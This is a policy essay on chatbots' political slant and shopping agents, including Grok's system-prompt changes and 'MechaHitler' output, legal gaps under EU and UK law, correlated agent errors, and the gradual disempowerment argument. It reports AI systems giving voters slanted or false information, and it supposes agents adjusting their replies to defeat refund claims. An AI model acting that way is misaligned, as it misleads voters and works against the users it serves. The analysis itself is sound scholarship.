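The AP told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to stop their systems from giving it. It repeated both messages before the municipal elections of March 2026. Some companies had said earlier they were taking such measures, but the AP found that these often failed.

The AP had no obvious way to force them. A data protection authority can fine a company that mishandles personal data, but a chatbot can recommend the wrong party without doing so. In February 2026 the AP was still waiting for its powers under the AI Act and rated progress on them as insufficient. It also enforces part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), but only against companies based in the Netherlands. The European Commission and the Irish regulator are responsible for ChatGPT.

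A court case from the same election campaign shows that a more specific rule can force a platform to change its apps. The DSA entitles users of the largest platforms to a timeline that does not rely on profiling. Meta offered one on Facebook and Instagram, but it was hard to find, and the apps kept switching users back. The AP had no power over Meta either. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, went straight to a Dutch court, which gave Meta two weeks to fix the problem or face penalties of up to €5 million. Meta got an extension until the end of December 2025 and then complied.

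Bits of Freedom could show that Meta had not properly provided a feature the law required. A Christian Democrat whom a chatbot advises to vote for the PVV cannot show a similar breach, because no law entitles her to a correct match.

### What xAI changed in Grok

As far as anyone knows, the distortion in the Dutch test was an accident. Grok's political answers, however, changed after Elon Musk had complained about them. Musk owns both xAI, the company that makes Grok, and X, the social network where Grok answers users' questions.

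In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, the instructions it receives before every conversation. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix.

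By 6 July xAI was instructing Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". When asked again about political violence, Grok linked the left with more incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had also told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

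The New York Times measured the change by repeatedly asking Grok 41 questions from a survey of political ideology. By 11 July, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An owner can evidently shift a chatbot's politics in days by editing a few sentences, but with poor aim. (xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, that week, so the instructions may not explain all of the movement.)

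On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness. Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". If this explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to copy Musk's politics, so intent is hard to establish even in this case.

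No regulator seems to have penalised xAI for Grok's political slant. Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission, but over insults to politicians. The Commission's formal investigation, opened in January 2026, concerns sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse with Grok. If regulators cannot enforce the law in such a case, she doubts that they will manage to do so with more contested content, and political slant is highly contested.

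American officials had more success with a narrower complaint. In July 2024, after President Biden withdrew from the election, Grok gave voters false deadlines for getting candidates onto the ballot. The chief election officials of five states wrote to Musk in early August, and X began directing people who asked about the election to an official website. The officials had no special power over chatbots, but X could hardly dispute a factual error about a deadline.

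### Payment, a sponsor and a purpose

The EU's regulation on political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025, nineteen days before the Dutch election. It requires each political advertisement to carry a label naming its sponsor, and it limits the use of personal data to target such advertisements. A message can fall under the regulation if it comes from a political actor, such as a party, or from someone acting for one, or if it is "liable and designed" to influence a vote or the making of a law. Normally, someone must also have paid for the message, produced it in-house or made it part of a campaign.

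The voting advice in the Dutch test meets none of these conditions. The PVV did not pay for the recommendations, so there is no sponsor to name, and nobody seems to have designed them to win votes. If the PVV had paid OpenAI for each recommendation, the regulation would have applied, even though the advice to voters would have been the same.

Grok comes closer to being covered by the law, because xAI wrote the instructions itself and in-house work can be covered without outside payment. A regulator would still have to show that xAI designed the answers to influence an election or a law. The company says it wants Grok to be politically neutral and truthful, and the instruction about politically incorrect claims mentions no party or vote.

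Even a clear breach might have gone unpunished in the Netherlands. Before the municipal elections in March 2026, a minister's letter published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications service, described the Dutch media regulator as only the "intended" supervisor. The minister had not yet sent parliament the bill to implement the regulation.

British election law also focuses mainly on campaigners. It limits what parties and other campaigners may spend, and it requires some online material to carry a statement of who is behind it. Unpaid posts need this statement only if they come from a party, a candidate or another listed kind of campaigner. A company that answers questions about rents is none of these, and it spends nothing on a campaign in the legal sense.

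British law makes it an offence to make a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election result, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe it. In 2010 an election court removed the MP Phil Woolas from his seat for statements about a rival in his leaflets. The offence does not cover false claims about a party's policies, and when a chatbot invents a scandal, there is usually no person who meant it to affect the result. Deceiving people about how an election is run, for instance by giving them the wrong polling day, can also be an offence, but only if someone intended to deceive them. Smakman's conclusion that British law offers no clear recourse for influence on opinion therefore seems to hold even during a campaign.

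### Intended use and strategic manipulation

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The provider must then meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The AP thinks AI systems that give voting advice should have to meet these requirements. A chatbot that almost never recommends the CDA to people who share the party's views would presumably fail the one on accuracy.

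However, a system's intended purpose depends largely on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a voting aid, so ChatGPT probably falls outside the category no matter how many people use it as one. British rules on medical devices have the same weakness with wellbeing apps.

The high-risk rules can have a perverse effect. Wahl.Chat, which researchers launched for the German election of February 2025, relies on party manifestos and tells users when a party has not addressed their question. Because its makers built it for elections, it is more exposed to these rules than ChatGPT, which may answer from a biased website. They could reply that it informs voters and does not try to influence them. The rules have no practical effect yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.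 The duties for this category now start in December 2027.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can do so. One of the four risks it names is harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The code mentions damage to democratic processes. Its definition of harmful manipulation does not require payment, a sponsor or, unlike Article 5, significant harm to anyone.

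On paper, this is the European measure that best fits a company that deliberately slants its model. Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, but that chapter contains the commitment on manipulation.

The word "strategic" is the difficulty, because the distortion in the Dutch test served nobody's strategy. One could call Musk's repeated interventions a strategy, but xAI would say that it was removing a bias Grok had picked up from the media. Companies also assess the risks themselves. One that wanted to rate this risk as low could cite the eight-week American trial in which hidden arguments hardly changed opinions. That would be a fair argument, although in the same project a slant had much more effect when people discussed the subject itself.

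### The duty to assess risks to elections

The DSA avoids most of these problems. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess every year how their services might harm civic discourse and elections, and to reduce the risks they find. Such a risk can come from lawful content, and it counts even if nobody intended it or paid for it. A company that neglects these duties can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

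The legislators, however, were thinking of services that carry other people's content, such as users' posts or the web pages that a search engine finds, whereas a chatbot's answer is largely the company's own product. The Commission dealt with this by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a question (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). But the designation came ten months after the Dutch election, and the duties start only at the turn of the year.

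The duties may not cover an answer about rents that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should look at the service more broadly, because training data and the ranking of outputs affect what millions of people read. They also point out that the DSA lists harm to media pluralism as a separate risk. If they are right, OpenAI would have to consider whether ChatGPT relies too heavily on a few newspapers, which could cause a slant in its answers about rents.

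Unlike ChatGPT, Grok is part of X, which the Commission designated as a very large online platform in 2023. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026) also reports this difference. X should therefore have considered how new instructions to Grok might affect political debate before they took effect. Of all the rules discussed here, this duty gave a regulator the strongest basis for acting on either incident.

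But the DSA does not define a negative effect on civic discourse. X could argue that a chatbot that expresses distrust of the media makes debate livelier, and the Commission would have to explain why that is wrong. The Commission is preparing more detailed guidance, and in November 2026 it opened a consultation on new election guidelines that deal with generative AI (*Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). The guidelines would apply only to services that the Commission has designated (The Brussels Times, *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity*, 2026).

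### Persuasion is lawful

Even if legislators closed all of these gaps, they would still have to explain what was wrong with moving Grok's answers to the right. Persuading people to switch parties is lawful. British newspapers tell their readers how to vote, and their owners often decide which party the paper backs. It is not obvious why the owner of a chatbot should have less freedom.

Most readers know their newspaper's politics, while a chatbot looks neutral. Rivals can also read a newspaper's editorials, but not a chatbot's private conversations. These differences are good reasons to make a company disclose a slant, but much weaker reasons to forbid one.

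The Dutch voter has a stronger complaint than Grok's users because she asked which party shared her views and got a wrong answer. That error is closer to a product fault than to persuasion. A court still could not compensate her, since she has lost no money and may never learn of the mistake.

A state that polices a chatbot's politics can also do harm. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. Some of the posts were vulgar and few people would defend them, but a government that can remove insults to a president can probably remove criticism too.

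In the United States, the First Amendment strongly limits such government power. It does not restrict private companies, so it gives users no protection from a slanted chatbot, and it may well protect the company that runs it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". It is still an open question whether a chatbot's output is speech at all, and the Character.AI case did not settle it.

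If it is, American law nearly reverses the European tests. Several European rules depend on intent, so a deliberate slant is easier to catch than an accidental one. Under the First Amendment, a deliberate slant resembles an editor's judgement and has the stronger claim to protection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in the same case that the answer might differ if a company left such decisions to an AI system. xAI's instructions for Grok may therefore be better protected than the accidental preference for the PVV the AP found.

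### When the government writes the test

Two weeks after Grok's posts about Hitler, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covers what the government buys, not what companies offer the public. This makes it easier to defend in court, because a customer may generally choose what to buy.

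The problem is how the order defines neutrality. It says that models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and its other examples, including critical race theory and "transgenderism", are also ideas that the American right opposes. The general wording would also cover a model with a conservative slant, but a company reading the order would know that a left-wing slant was more likely to lose it a contract. Companies often build their public chatbots on the same models that they sell to the government, so they may find it simplest to adjust both. The president who signed the order is also a politician whom those chatbots have to describe to voters every day.

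The order is more sensible in allowing a model to express ideological judgements if the user asked for them or can easily see that they are there, and in letting a supplier comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. An agency can check whether a company has disclosed its instructions without deciding which opinions are neutral.

British law requires licensed broadcasters to treat politics with due impartiality. Ofcom, which is independent of the government, enforces the rule, and few people suspect it of working for the party in power. Parliament could in principle apply a similar rule to chatbots, but it would be harder to enforce. Ofcom can replay a news bulletin that every viewer saw, whereas a chatbot gives each user a different answer. Ofcom would therefore have to judge samples of conversations, and the companies would dispute the samples.

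### Disclosure, audits and access for researchers

Publishing a chatbot's instructions worked rather well in July 2025. Because xAI had put Grok's system prompt online, reporters could quote the new lines within about two days. No law required xAI to publish the prompt, and it had promised to do so only after the embarrassment in May. A legal duty to publish each change, with its date, would cost companies little and would not require anyone to judge the politics of the instructions.

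Disclosing a model's instructions would still miss a lot. A company can slant a model through training, which leaves no instruction to publish. The effects of an instruction are also hard to predict from its wording, as xAI found out. The Dutch test probably involved no instruction that could have been disclosed.

Audits can detect a slant whatever its cause. The AP's method compares each recommendation with the parties' own positions, so the auditor does not have to decide which party deserves support or where the political centre lies. The New York Times' test is more open to dispute because it needs a left-to-right scale. Goutbeek proposes independent ratings for AI companions, modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes the scores. A similar body could run the Dutch test before every election and publish the results without banning anything.

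That would help people who ask which party suits them. It would do less for a voter who asks about rents for a year and never mentions a party, because there is no agreed list of the facts a fair answer about rents should contain. The audits the DSA requires will not settle what a fair answer should contain either. The companies also choose and pay the auditors.

Outside researchers may get further. From January 2027, those vetted by regulators will be able to ask OpenAI for data to study risks to elections, and others will have a right to publicly accessible data from ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI could show how often people ask about politics and which sources the answers draw on. But the most useful records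 are private conversations, and OpenAI will have good reasons not to hand them over in full. Companies may also resist for worse reasons. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 partly because it had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

The AP proposes that chatbots refuse to give voting advice. Van der Burgt compares requests for such advice to requests for help making improvised weapons, which chatbots already refuse. Refusing treats every party alike, but a broad refusal would also stop chatbots from helping people understand voting aids. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who do not understand some of a voting aid's statements end up clicking at random, and that a chatbot can explain the terms. In his team's study, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot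 and to feel better informed afterwards.

Zhu advises asking chatbots about the parties rather than for a recommendation, and companies could build the same distinction into their chatbots. ChatGPT would then explain what the CDA wants to do about rents but decline to recommend a party. That would prevent most of the errors in the Dutch test. It would not have changed what Grok told people about political violence, because they had not asked it how to vote.

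## How the harms could grow as more people use assistants

Chatbots are still a minor source of news for Dutch voters, but the use of AI assistants is growing fast worldwide. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from just over 900 million in February, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). It has more than 100 million paying accounts, including business plans.

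People mostly use ChatGPT to find information, get practical advice and write. These made up 77% of use in a study of 1.5 million conversations by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming, according to Tech Digest. Requests for information alone rose from 14% to 24% of conversations in the year to July 2025. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT was handling about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

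People ask assistants questions far more often than they let them make decisions. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026. They can browse, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to Europe. Subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through a ChatGPT wallet, Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

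More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers shops in the fraud-prevention company's network, counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous year's peak season. If the two figures were comparable and growth continued at that rate for another year, agents would place about one order in 31, but growth from a tiny base rarely stays that fast.

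### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

More users multiply every harm described so far. Wider use could also change what the harms are like, starting with how errors add up across a market. Suppose each of N assistants misjudges what a certain kettle is worth. Some overrate it and others underrate it, and the variance of these biases is s². If any two assistants' biases have a correlation of r, the average bias has this variance:

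s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

The formula comes from adding N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by N². With 1,000 assistants and no correlation, the variance of the average is 0.001s². With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 0.3s², or about 300 times as much.

If a typical assistant is wrong by £3, the market is typically wrong by about 9p in the first case, where errors are independent, and £1.65 in the second, where they are correlated. Independent errors tend to cancel because one assistant's mistake in favour of the kettle offsets another's mistake against it. Shared errors point the same way, so the variance cannot fall below rs² however many assistants are added.

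A market with few agents has the same problem even if their errors are unrelated. *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse, an agent launched in September 2026, placed 51% of the agent orders that Forter recorded in late November, while Grok placed 22% and ChatGPT 18%. When shares are unequal, the variance of the average is s² times the sum of the squared shares, or about 0.34s² here. This is slightly higher than the variance for a thousand assistants whose errors have a correlation of 0.3.

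Nobody seems to have measured r for shopping or political advice, but there is evidence that it is above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them, so better models may not solve this. The Dutch test also found a shared error. Chatbots from four companies together put the same two parties first in more than half of cases.

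The correlation is also clearly below one, since the desk mat's new title raised sales a lot with one model and hardly at all with another.

One legal advantage of shared errors is that they make claims easier to pool. If one model gave everyone the same bad advice, a single test could reveal the problem and one order could correct it.

### Memory and habit

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promotes the agents partly on the grounds that they "learn what matters to you". This makes them more useful, but also harder to leave. After three years, the woman's assistant has stored the width of her worktop, her mother's allergies and which delivery driver leaves parcels in the rain. A rival assistant would find her the £20 kettle, but explaining all this again would take her an evening. Few people would do that to save £3 a year, so the company that owns her assistant can take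 at least that much from her each year without losing her as a customer, even if she knows about it.

Habit may add to this. According to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work. But people may use it more because they find it useful rather than out of habit, and if the figures leave out people who stopped using it, they overstate how much a typical new user's use grows.

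So far the market looks open to competition. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Muse took half of all agent orders within three months of its launch. These figures show that people will try a new assistant, but not that many long-standing users abandoned an old one. ChatGPT's total audience kept growing, so much of the change may have come from new users and from people who use two assistants.

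Lock-in is therefore a reasonable prediction, but there is little direct evidence for it. It will probably be strongest for people who are attached to an assistant as well as used to it, as some users of GPT-4o were. Agents may strengthen it for everyone else. Keverenge reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, and once a school, a dentist and a landlord all write to somebody's Dot, replacing it will be like changing an email address. A right to move the stored data would help with details such as the worktop and the allergies, but the user would still have to give the dentist and other contacts a new address.

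### When there is nobody left to compare with

Researchers and courts usually show that something causes harm by comparing people who were exposed to it with people who were not. Suppose one shopper in ten uses an assistant that takes commission. Those shoppers pay £23 for a kettle and everyone else pays £20, so the comparison reveals the £3 harm. If nine in ten shoppers use such an assistant, nearly every sale carries a commission, and the shops raise the price to £23 for all customers. A lawyer who compares users with non-users then finds no difference, although everyone is paying £3 too much.

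The people who still avoid assistants will also become less typical. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that visits to American shops from AI services led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits. That comparison requires plenty of shoppers who arrive in other ways, and it is already hard to interpret. PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that heavy AI shoppers expected to spend 46% more than average, so they might have bought more anyway. If only one person in fifty avoids assistants in ten years, those who do may be very old, very poor or very suspicious of technology companies.

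Researchers can get around this for now by paying people to stop using assistants, as in the trial that offered ChatGPT users $40 a week. They would have to offer much more if people needed an assistant to do their jobs or deal with their bank. Such a trial also takes the assistant away from one person while his friends keep theirs. If his friends have stopped going to the pub because they are talking to their AI companions, they still won't be there during his two weeks without one, and the trial will understate the effect assistants have had on him.

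Experiments that compare two designs still work when everybody uses chatbots, because researchers can give some people a warm chatbot and others a cold one. A court needs this kind of comparison when it asks whether a safer design would have prevented an injury. But these experiments cannot detect a harm that every design causes. A court would also have trouble treating such a harm as a breach of the standard of care, since every other company would be doing the same thing.

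No study seems to have measured how much this loss of comparison will weaken the evidence, but the logic is simple enough to act on, and acting early takes little effort. Dots became available on the expensive plan before the cheap one and in America before Europe, so researchers who survey people before each launch can compare groups that would otherwise be fairly similar. Regulators could also require the largest companies to keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on a version without paid placement or long-term memory.

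### Agents dealing with other agents

In an example from OpenAI, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. This gets one customer $300 back, but if most customers have such an agent, the shop faces a claim on nearly every television it later discounts. The shop might drop the policy, stop discounting, or have its own agent handle the claims. That agent might adjust its replies until fewer claims succeed, making refunds harder to get even though no person decided they should be.

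This is a guess about how shops would respond, but specialists worry about the general pattern. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report written for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes settings by who can make rules for the agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. When several companies put agents into a shared marketplace, each controls only its own, and they all depend on agreed rules. On the open internet there may be no common rules. Failures can then arise from interactions between agents that no single company can control. The report also cites an international scientific assessment that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent goes wrong.

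A user who approves each purchase is still a safeguard, but a weak one. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, points out that the user never sees the products the agent dropped. The article also describes a test in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop, a dozen eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79 depending on who was buying. None of the volunteers could have discovered this alone. Agents could routinely detect such differences if they pooled the prices they saw, which is a point in their favour, but somebody would have to build them to do it.

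Manchon uses the term "functional innocence" to describe how legal responsibility disappears along a chain of decisions, each of which somebody can defend. American prosecutors dealt with one version of this problem when landlords used RealPage's software to set rents. The Justice Department sued both RealPage and the landlords, and a proposed settlement restricts the data that RealPage's models may use. That worked because the landlords shared one supplier. It would be much harder to pick a defendant if rents rose because forty landlords' agents, from six suppliers, had each learned to react to the others.

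The evidence here comes mainly from simulations such as Microsoft's. Agents place only one order in thousands, so few real markets can behave this way yet.

### Many reasonable handovers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power, through a long series of handovers to AI that each made sense at the time.

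Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so have a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. An ideology, even a harmful one, needs living followers.

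If AI does more of the work and the thinking, the second kind of influence shrinks, and the first becomes easier to ignore. AI would also serve existing bad incentives more efficiently, such as the incentive to keep people scrolling. The losses of influence could reinforce one another. A company that grew rich by replacing workers could spend the money on shaping opinion and policy, which would help it replace more. A business that resisted by insisting on human checks would lose customers to one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk existential because people might eventually be unable to get even basic necessities.

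The three harms would be early and minor parts of this process. Preferencing weakens consumer choice, political slant weakens voting, and companions supply affection that people used to have to get from one another. The woman's first handover is reasonable, since she saves an hour and loses £3. So is the next one, when she lets the agent choose her energy supplier. It is less clear whether the thousandth handover would be reasonable, or whether she could take the decisions back by then.

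| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People hand choices over to AI | Good for advice, thin for purchases and votes |
| AI can change those choices | Strong in experiments, weak in ordinary use |
| The economy and the state need people less | Early and disputed |
| They then serve people less well | A historical argument with counterexamples |
| Losses in one area speed up losses in others | Plausible, mostly conjecture |
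| People cannot reverse the process | Conjecture |

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Kulveit and colleagues point to research that links mass schooling and wider political rights to the state's need for workers and soldiers. But retired people supply little labour and no soldiers, and democracies treat them rather generously because they vote. Norway also remains a democracy despite its large oil income. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote in a system that still depends on their children's work, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Nobody can test what would happen in a state that needs almost no workers or soldiers.

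### Replies to the argument

**Competition between assistants** should limit how badly any of them can treat its users. American courts have so far helped competition a little. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted an order that had kept a Perplexity agent out of Amazon's shop, because "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", as Manchon quotes it. The case continues. If shops cannot easily shut out independent agents, people will have more agents to choose from. But in the gradual disempowerment argument, competition drives the handovers. More competition would give the woman a better agent and more reasons to let the agent decide.

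**Users also learn.** People got better at recognising spam, and something similar may be happening with assistants. In the eight-week trial of hidden political arguments, users came to rate the slanted assistant as slightly more biased. Adobe found that shoppers who arrived from an AI service spent 94% more time browsing than other visitors, so evidently many of them do not just accept the first suggestion. Adobe's figures cover only people who clicked on a link, not those who let an agent browse for them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies develop such "antibodies" but doubt that they will develop fast enough, because AI can produce new forms of persuasion faster than people get used to the old ones. Neither their paper nor the evidence above measures these two speeds.

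**The benefits grow too.** If an assistant saves each of ten million people £20 a year and its preferencing costs each of them £3, they are £170 million a year better off, and a law that drove the assistant off the market would hurt them. This is a strong reason to aim laws at the preferencing rather than the assistant. It is a weaker answer to the concern of Kulveit and colleagues that people will lose control, because they expect people to be prosperous for much of that process. They call it relative disempowerment when people grow richer but control a shrinking share of what happens.

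**Progress might stall.** *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. The argument does need AI to keep improving, probably for decades. Nothing in 2026 suggested an interruption, so it would be unwise to rely on one.

**AI's effects may depend on how fast institutions change.** In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI does very well, and open-ended tasks, where it does less well. If they are right, there is time to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider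 the most neglected defence.

Black Friday offers some support for this view. Agents that could buy a kettle had been available for months, but people still placed nearly all their orders themselves. The view fits governments and large employers best, because budgets, unions and procurement rules slow them down. It fits the three harms less well, because people do not need an institution's permission to install a companion or a shopping agent. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse passed 20 million downloads in under three months. Individual habits could therefore change years before courts and regulators adapt to deal with the consequences.
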